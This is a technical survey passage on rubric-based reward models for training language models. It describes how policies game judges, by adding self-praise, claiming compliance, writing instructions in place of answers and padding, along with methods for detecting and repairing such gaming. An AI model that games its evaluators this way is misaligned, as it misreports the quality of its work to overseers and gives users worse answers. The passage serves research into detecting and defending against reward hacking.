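Skywork's second generation learned from 26 million pairs. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with OpenRS, a rubric system developed at Alibaba. OpenRS uses a "meta-rubric", a written guide to which criteria matter and which failures are inexcusable, instead of a fixed rubric for each prompt. For each pair of answers, a judge lists the differences, writes weighted criteria that fit them, and scores each criterion from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). Software then computes the weighted average.

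Experts wrote the first version of the general guide. A model then edited it repeatedly, and the researchers kept the edits that best predicted human choices on about 2,000 pairs. The judge itself received no training. With Qwen3-8B as the basis for both systems, the results were:

| System | RewardBench v2 | PPE (Chinese) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
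| OpenRS | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |

OpenRS has the higher average, but each system did better on two benchmarks. OpenRS did far better on RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a grader from content, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader recognises correct reasoning. The preference model did better on RewardBench v2 and on PPE, which measures agreement with people's preferences. OpenRS writes out its analysis before giving a judgment, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

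Jia and colleagues compared three rewards directly by using each to train a 235-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, keeping everything else the same. The rewards were a preference model, full OpenRS, and a version of OpenRS that scores each answer on its own, which is closer to an ordinary rubric.

| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
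|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| OpenRS, single answers | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| OpenRS, pairs | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

Most of the difference comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 74.6 with the preference model, 74.4 with scoring single answers against criteria, and 75.6 with comparing pairs. The preference model gave the highest score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. With one run per reward, differences this small may be noise.

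The OpenRS judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than writing the answers did. Many developers would struggle to justify that much compute for a one-point gain.

Experiments with images in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) help separate the rubric's contribution from the judge's. A model wrote rubrics from a small number of human comparisons between images, and the researchers measured how often various graders agreed with people. HPSv3, a trained preference model, agreed on 76.9% of pairs in its own project's test set but only 60.2% in another benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 76.6% and 75.1% without a rubric, and on 78.3% and 78.9% with one. Most of Gemini's lead over HPSv3 on the second benchmark therefore came from using a strong general model, and the rubric added 3.8 points.

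### How much of a rubric score is open to inspection

A rubric score is also partly opaque, because a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion and nobody can fully explain how it does so. But the criteria, weights and formula are all open to inspection, and the language model judges only narrow questions that a person can answer independently.

Suppose the bicarbonate answer that recommends 780 mEq outscores the nearly complete one. A preference model gives the developer only two scores. The developer can ask another model to explain them, but in the tests by He and colleagues such explanations failed more than half the time. With a rubric, the developer can see that the judge marked the dangerous answer as giving a safe dose. A doctor can confirm from the text that the judge was wrong, add an acceptable range to the criterion, and have all the answers regraded.

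In a real case from the RLCF study, a user asked for a Spanish translation, and the policy produced one good answer and one string of gibberish in several languages. The plain judge gave both 100. With the checklist, the judge gave the good answer 95.2 and the gibberish 0, but the program that checked for Spanish passed both. A developer can find and fix that program. In another example, the Skywork reward model gave 33.1 and 8.0 to two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense". The gap may have a sensible basis, but the scores don't show what it is.

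This defence works only if the judge follows the written standard. There is good evidence that the wording matters. When Jia and colleagues replaced the refined meta-rubric with the original, keeping the judge and its other instructions the same, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 85.4 on RewardBench v2 and from 82.3 to 74.6 on PPE. But they concede that a judge that sees two answers may first form an overall preference, which could then bias its verdicts on the criteria. A developer can test for this with edited answers, as the experts who worked with Mehta and colleagues did.

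Some methods are less open to inspection, for instance those in which the judge returns a single overall score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) notes that generative reward models, which write an explanation before scoring, are easier to interpret than models that output only a score, but less consistent from one run to the next. They also write a new explanation each time, so there is no fixed standard to correct.

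Scale is a more serious limit because nobody will read 130,000 checklists. Bai and colleagues made the same complaint about preference labels. A rubric makes each score easy to explain, but a large collection of rubrics can still teach a model something that no one intended. Because the criteria are text, though, a developer can search them, count how often they reward something like extra detail, and give experts a sample to read.

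### Preference models that write rubrics

Hybrids learn from comparisons, as preference models do, but write criteria before they judge. They suit developers who have many comparisons and few experts.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rubric-RM, which consists of two fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% accuracy across a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best rival of similar size. The rivals used older base models, so a better comparison is with Qwen3-8B doing the same two jobs without fine-tuning, which reached 57.7%.

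The criteria are only as good as the comparisons they are derived from. Existing preference models, including Skywork's, ranked the answers in the medical and scientific part of Rubric-RM's training data. The rubrics for those fields therefore put into words choices made by preference models rather than by doctors or scientists.

Rubric-RM trains its rubric writer and its judge separately, by imitation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the two to work together in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with imitation and then alternates between two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the rubric writer stays fixed while the judge earns a reward for picking the answer labeled as better. In the second, the judge stays fixed while the rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric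 leads the judge to pick that answer. The judge trains first because the rubric writer's early exploration would otherwise make the training signal very noisy. The method raised average performance on reward-model benchmarks by 4.7%.

Neither stage checks whether the rubric contains the right reason for a preference, so training can favour a criterion that just rewards confident wording. This may partly explain why the policy Liu and Wang trained on Rubric-ARM with GRPO learned to praise its own answers.

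Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, address the danger of bad rubrics, which they first measured on 300 difficult pairs. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics, and 49.3% with poor ones. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse, which exaggerates the gap. A rubric chosen at random from those Qwen3-8B wrote for itself barely helped, raising accuracy to 62.4%.

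Their remedy starts by measuring how each rubric $r$ shifts the judge towards the right answer:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid r) - \log p(\text{wrong answer} \mid r)$$

Suppose that without a rubric the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so the margin is 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 has a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading of 16 rubrics for each pair of answers. DPO then trains the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics, and GRPO trains the judge to tell the two kinds apart. When the trained judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it decides without using the rubric.

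Kawabata and Sugawara built 20,000 preference pairs for DPO with C2, and built others for comparison with a judge trained on the same comparisons to reason without rubrics. Training on the C2 pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy from 12.8 to 25.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while the rubric-free judge's pairs raised it to 19.0. Qwen3-8B rose from 37.4 to 40.9 with C2 and to 38.2 with the rubric-free judge. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but it stayed roughly two points ahead on RewardBench when the rubric-free judge used the same computing budget to vote over several attempts.

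Rubrics from a larger model can improve a judge much more than C2 does. The Tulu judge averaged 55.0% on four benchmarks without rubrics and 58.3% with C2. Giving the original judge rubrics written by Qwen3-32B raised its average to 70.4%. For the stronger Qwen3-8B judge, Qwen3-32B's rubrics and C2 did equally well.

A developer with expert-written rubrics should be careful about borrowing C2's main idea, which is to let the judge reject a rubric. This makes sense when a small model wrote the rubric, but if a doctor wrote it, the judge would be overruling the doctor based on what it had learned from other people's comparisons. A safer way to use comparisons is to look for pairs where experts prefer one answer but the other scores higher on the rubric. The experts can then decide whether each disagreement comes from a missing criterion, a wrong weight or a mistaken verdict.

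## How models game a rubric and how to detect it

The rubric score nearly always rises during training, and you can't tell why from the score alone. The answers may have improved, or the judge may be crediting criteria that the answers don't meet. The judge may also be grading every criterion correctly while the answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

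Suppose the policy learns to add "This plan provides a safe initial dose" to answer B, which recommends all 780 mEq of bicarbonate. If the judge wrongly credits the safe-dose criterion, B's score rises from 13/23 to 18/23. In the GRPO group with A, C and D, B's advantage rises from −1 to +0.30. C and D, which both give the right dose, each drop from −0.33 to −0.90. This error makes the dangerous answer more likely and the two safe ones less likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and warns that if it recurs across many groups, the policy can learn to write generic statements instead of the facts the rubric requires.

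Even if the judge makes no mistakes, an answer can meet all seven criteria, score 23/23, and also say that nobody needs to check the patient's potassium. Bicarbonate can lower potassium dangerously, but no criterion covers potassium, so this answer beats the safer answer A.

A developer can tell these faults apart by regrading the answers. If a better judge applies the same rubric and the score falls, the fault is in the training judge. If the score holds but doctors judging without the rubric prefer the untrained model's answers, the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues ran both tests in May 2026, using language models instead of doctors.

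### A weak judge and a strong one

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Models wrote the rubrics, which came from RubricHub. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was the reference. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both medicine and science. It gave credit when the majority did not in about 5% of verdicts in each field, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 10% of medical verdicts and 20% of science verdicts. The panel also graded the policy's answers throughout training, but its grades never affected the policy.

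Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the panel graded the answers. The exploitation rate measures how much of the newly earned credit is false:

$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)} J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at check $t$ but not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. $J_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits the safe dose (5 points), the reason for partial correction (4) and the calculation steps (3), and the safe dose is the only one of these that all three panel models reject. The exploitation rate is then 5/12, or 42%.

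| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of the new credit it gave was false by the panel's standard. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, but the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy's score also rose, from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, and then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still at 31.6 at step 450. Larger policies did not reduce the exploitation. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

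The exploitation rate could rise somewhat even if the policy weren't getting better at fooling the judge. The policy writes new answers at each check, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and as real progress slows, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. The drop in panel and HealthBench scores is better evidence that training had gone wrong.

### How judges go wrong

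Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had a model describe and sort them. The bicarbonate examples here are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Credits "patient data" when the answer uses the weight and pH but ignores the PCO₂ |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Credits the reason for partial correction because the answer recommends a partial dose, though it never explains why |
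| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Credits the safe dose because the answer discusses safe dosing in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and at every stage of training. In a third of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. The judges made this mistake even though they were instructed to fail a criterion if any part was unmet. Atomic criteria prevent it because each contains only one requirement.

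### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also learn to write for the judge instead of the reader. In Liu and Wang's experiment, Rubric-ARM's GRPO policy began declaring that its own responses met the requirements. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme case with RubricHub's model-written science rubrics.

They compared two ways to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximise its score. In the other, on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the next-token probabilities of the larger model, which was again given the rubric. They then trained both policies with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

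After 600 steps, a search for phrases claiming correctness or compliance flagged 75.2% of the imitation policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. One prompt asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, under an extra constraint. The imitation policy's answer claimed to contain the full derivation, run to at least 7,000 words and meet the rubric criteria, and it got full marks. The distilled policy's answer gave actual formulas and scored 0.65.

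The researchers then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions not to reward such claims and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing from the answer or was only a heading. The new instructions alone lowered the imitation policy's average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the quotation check lowered it to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognise missing content, but the original prompt required only true-or-false verdicts, with no explanation or evidence.

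The distilled policy's average hardly changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers regraded only flagged answers and few of this policy's answers were flagged. On a separate held-out test, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar rules, and the gap was much smaller. The distilled policy led 0.829 to 0.815 at 7 billion parameters and 0.735 to 0.682 at 3 billion.

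Full marks on every answer to a prompt are a warning sign of gaming. By step 600, all eight of the imitation policy's answers earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups. The policy can learn from such a group only through other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty. Some of these prompts may simply have become easy, which a developer can check by regrading a sample.

A phrase search finds only the tricks its author has thought of. In another run, the larger model had no instruction to maximise the score, and the policy that imitated it learned to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that the answer should "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications", and received 30 points out of 30. The researchers detected this with a different rule, which looks for at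 least five bullet points that begin with words such as "Discuss". By step 896 the rule flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### When the judge is right and the answers get worse

A better judge does nothing about missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

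| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong judge still helped. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the overall rating fell by more than twice as much in medicine.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the remaining damage comes from what rubrics reward. A model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the judge has to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell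 from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The imbalance arises because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. In the bicarbonate rubric, 22 of the 23 points reward including something, and the remaining point is a pitfall that penalises failing to mention the risks. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to the model that wrote the rubric made this outcome likely. Each pitfall had to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and carry a weight of −1 or −2, while an essential criterion was worth 5. Pitfalls made up 13% of the criteria in that medical dataset but, at those weights, less than 10% of the points.

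Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion criteria and 22.5% on avoidance criteria. The trained policy's overall rating also fell less on HealthBench conversations, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But the policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, so the smaller drop may be due to the kind of question rather than the balance of the rubric.

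All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric to see whether the damage went away. Their analysis of factual claims also complicates the explanation, because answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims but also more claims overall, and the proportion that were false was almost unrelated to the inclusion score. Longer answers gave the policy more chances to be wrong. The added false claims still matter in medicine, where one wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is true.

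### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, reports the same reversal and tests another cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with a weighted sum. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case. One of them requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

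The researchers then kept every training criterion word for word and changed only how the judge's verdicts were combined. When the judge gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. With one overall mark for the whole rubric, it rose to 36.7. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone explains little of the improvement.

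About a third of the loss, or slightly more, therefore comes from adding up separate criteria, which lets easy points make up for missed essentials. The rest is consistent with Mahmoud's explanation, because no way of combining the verdicts can penalise something that no criterion mentions, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

### How far to trust a panel of models

Both studies measured quality with language models, which can make the same mistakes as each other and as the judge under test. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 in the two fields, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. By this measure the panel was no more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, so part of the 15% to 21%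 exploitation rate may come from the panel's own mistakes. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more reliable because the gap between it and the panel is larger and the HealthBench results confirm it.

The comparison without rubrics also used criteria. The models had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Many doctors would agree with that standard, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, so different instructions might have produced a figure well below 78.4%.

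Changing the model that compares the answers can matter even more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare trained and untrained answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. A developer who used only one of them to evaluate the trained science model would have reached a confident conclusion that the other contradicted. When models disagree this much, experts have to read the answers.

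### When gaming begins

Detectors are hard to test on an ordinary training run because nobody knows when the gaming started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. Because they knew which part of the reward was the bonus, they could track the judge's ordinary score separately.

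Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Two of those six used HealthBench, one with a bonus for self-praise and the other with a bonus for blessings. The model learned to add blessings after 68 steps and self-praise after 460. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, probably because training rewarded them along with the good content. Self-praise appeared late but lowered the HealthBench score the most. That policy finished at 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus.

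A run that shows no sign of gaming at step 300 can still develop it later. Once gaming began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, so a developer who checks every 100 steps could miss the start.

The researchers also built an agent to detect when gaming began from ordinary training logs, without access to the separate scores. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and measured it. The best version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three runs. A single answer that ends with self-praise looks harmless, and the pattern appears only when such endings become common. However, the planted bonus was large and simple. A real judge may have several weaker biases at once, which would be harder to find.

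A simpler approach is to compare two judges over time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades held-out answers every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the "overclaim fraction", which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger one rejects, and the difference between the two judges' scores. If one judge is always stricter by the same amount, the difference stays constant, so only a widening difference counts as a warning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of judges for mathematics, offers a usable threshold. It records exploitation when the share of wrong answers that use a given loophole and get past the judge is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row.

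A developer can also test the reward before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Training on that reward therefore encouraged a policy to name more items and barely penalized it for omitting the key advice.

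### The self-internalization gap

The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced, needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes on its own with how it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Take a saved version of the policy and 300 test prompts. Put each prompt's rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers.
2. For each answer, compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives it with the rubric in view. Call this $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$.
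3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same answer. Call this $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all 3,000 answers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{ij}\right), \qquad n = 300,\ K = 10$$

5. Repeat this for later versions of the policy, and keep the version where $\Delta$ is highest.

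Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it. The gap is −0.30, so a typical token is about 1.35 times likelier when the rubric is in the prompt. If the gap later shrinks to −0.10, the policy has learned to write much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. A sentence that fools the judge doesn't shrink the gap unless the policy would also write it when prompted to follow the criteria.

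The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, both peaked at step 250, while the training judge's score was still rising near the end. The measure depends on the answers written with the rubric not getting worse during training, and the panel scored these between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout that run. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the trained model's best score without it.

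The practical gain was modest. Across three sizes of policy, the version with the highest $\Delta$ scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best version on the panel, while the version chosen by the training judge's score fell 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. Each result comes from a single training run. A more serious limit is that the measure takes the rubric as its standard. If the rubric omits potassium, the policy can close the gap completely and still give dangerous advice about it.

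### Which checks to run

Some checks need only the answers and verdicts that training already produces, so a developer can run them continuously and use the panel and the experts only when one of these checks suggests a problem. But comparing judges on the same rubric can't reveal missing criteria, so someone should also compare answers without the rubric, even if every other check finds no problem. The call counts below assume that a judge grades a whole rubric in one call.

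| Sign to look for | How to measure it | Cost | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for empty additions or ignores lost advice | Before training, edit 300 answers in four ways, including a paraphrase as a control, and regrade them | About 1,500 calls to the training judge, plus the editing | Both |
| Answers claim to be correct or complete | Search for such phrases, then regrade flagged answers and require quotations | The search is almost free; one call per flagged answer | Judge errors |
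| Every answer in a group gets full marks | Count these groups at each step and regrade a sample | Almost free | Judge errors, or a rubric that is too easy |
| Answers grow while avoidance criteria stay flat | Sort the criteria once, then plot length and both kinds of verdict | One sorting pass by a model, then almost free | Missing criteria |
| The training judge and a stronger judge drift apart | Grade the same held-out answers with both every 20 steps | One call to the stronger judge per answer | Judge errors |
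| A growing share of new credit is false | Compute the exploitation rate on 300 prompts every 25 steps | 900 calls to frontier models per check | Judge errors |
| The policy stops moving towards the rubric | Plot the self-internalization gap | 3,000 sampled answers per check, each scored twice by the policy; no judge | Judge errors |
| Readers without the rubric prefer the old policy | Compare old and new answers blind, in both orders | 3,000 calls for 500 prompts and three models, or about a day of an expert's time for 100 pairs at five minutes each | Both, especially missing criteria |

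## Changing the rubric or the training run to reduce gaming

When a check finds gaming, the simplest response is to return to the last good version of the policy and end training. To improve the policy further, the developer has to change the rubric, the judge or the way the reward uses them. A stronger judge prevents many cases where a response gets credit for a criterion it doesn't meet, but it can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions. Most remedies therefore change the criteria, either before or during training.

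### Attacking the rubric before training

A policy might need hundreds of training steps to find a gap such as the missing potassium criterion in the bicarbonate rubric, but another model can look for it in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search with a method called RubricArmor, published in October 2026:

1. An attacker model reads the prompt and the rubric, writes an answer that should get full marks while failing the task, and names the defect.
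2. The judge grades the answer. If it misses any criterion, the attacker can revise it.
3. If it gets full marks, a second model decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm. This model sees the prompt, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
5. The judge grades the answer again. The change stands only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

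The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

The test in step 5 suits the equally weighted rubrics that Yang and colleagues used, but it is too weak for rubrics with expert-assigned weights. For those, the developer should also require the flawed answer to score below a sound one. Suppose the repair model adds "Says to monitor potassium" with a weight of 1. The dangerous answer, which meets all the original criteria but says nobody needs to check potassium, drops from 23/23 to 23/24, or 0.96, and passes the test. It still scores higher than answer A, which doesn't mention potassium and gets 21/24, or 0.88. If the model instead adds the pitfall "Says that potassium does not need checking" with a weight of −5, the dangerous answer gets 23/28, or 0.82, and A gets 26/28, or 0.93.

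Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in one pass identified the better of two answers 70.1% of the time across nine test sets, and attack and repair raised this to 77.1%. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics on the best answers, reached 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a complete flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, probably because some of the resulting repairs penalised valid answers. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

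Repaired rubrics improved training less for stronger policies. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts. On AlpacaEval, with scores corrected for length, training with repaired rubrics beat training with one-pass rubrics by 6.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy but by only 0.7 for Qwen3-4B, which started much higher. On HealthBench-Hard, which uses physician-written criteria, the advantage was 1.8 to 2.6 points. The researchers did not track false credit during these runs, so the evidence that the repairs reduced gaming is indirect.

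The same model played every role except the judge. If it hasn't learned that bicarbonate lowers potassium, it will neither try that attack nor confirm the defect. A doctor could take over step 3, which only requires reading one flawed answer and one alleged defect. The method also requires several rounds of model calls for each prompt, done once before training, though more than half of the prompts stopped early.

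### Criteria against self-praise

Some tricks recur on every prompt, so the same criterion can be used against them in every rubric. In early runs for *AdvancedIF*, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. In response, the researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

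The paper's evidence that this works is limited to examples. When asked for jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, a policy trained without the two criteria followed each joke with a note on which requirements the joke met, then rewrote the whole set several times. A policy trained with the criteria gave five jokes and stopped. The paper does not report how often each policy gave answers like the first.

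These criteria were powerful because the reward was all or nothing, so an answer with even one boast received no reward. In a weighted sum, a boast can still raise the score if the penalty is too small. Answer B's false claim to give a safe dose gains 5 points if the judge believes it, so a protective criterion worth 1 point would still leave the answer 4 points ahead. The developer should make the penalty larger than the weight of the heaviest criterion that a boast could fake, or set the reward to zero when an answer boasts.

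A judge that accepts an answer's boasts may also fail to penalise them. *AdvancedIF* therefore trained its judge on experts' verdicts and explanations. The judge's agreement with experts on held-out answers, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini's. The training used roughly 19,000 prompts and required far more expert labour than writing two criteria.

Neither criterion covers padding or false claims. Code can enforce a word limit, which stops the worst padding. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" is harder to apply because it requires knowledge of the subject. It works better to name the likely errors, or to give the judge a source, as Bhattarai and colleagues did.

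### New criteria from the policy's own answers

A fixed list covers only the tricks that someone expected. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write new criteria while the policy trains. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a human-written rubric and adds to it at every training step:

1. The current policy answers a prompt, and so does a comparison model, either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
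2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads one answer from each, along with the existing rubric, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Its instructions tell it to look for signs of gaming.
3. It turns these differences into criteria with positive weights. Each criterion must come from something in one of the two answers, not from the model's own knowledge.
4. After eight such comparisons, another call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
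5. The judge grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty again at the next step.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of prompts with human-written, weighted rubrics. One had 1,500 general prompts, and the other had 1,864 expert-written problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with 18 criteria each. For comparison, o3-mini also wrote rubrics for the same prompts.

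| Test | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics | Human-written plus new criteria (untrained policy as comparison) | Human-written plus new criteria (previous step as comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out general rubrics | 58.8 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.5 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
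| Held-out expert rubrics | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.6 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

The first four rows come from training on the general prompts and the last three from training on the expert problems. The reported gain of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics is on AlpacaEval, and correcting for length reduces it to at most 3.5 points. The gains are about 4 points on Arena-Hard, about 2 on GPQA-Diamond, and less than 1 on GSM8K. The gains on held-out rubrics are also small, but those rubrics contain only human-written criteria, so the policy did not improve merely by satisfying o3-mini.

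The table also shows that human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on both held-out sets and on AlpacaEval before length correction. However, the held-out criteria follow the human authors' style, and the two kinds of rubric scored almost the same on GPQA-Diamond and length-corrected AlpacaEval.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum and the rubric contains only some of its terms, the error in the gradient satisfies

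$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le S \sum_{k \in \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

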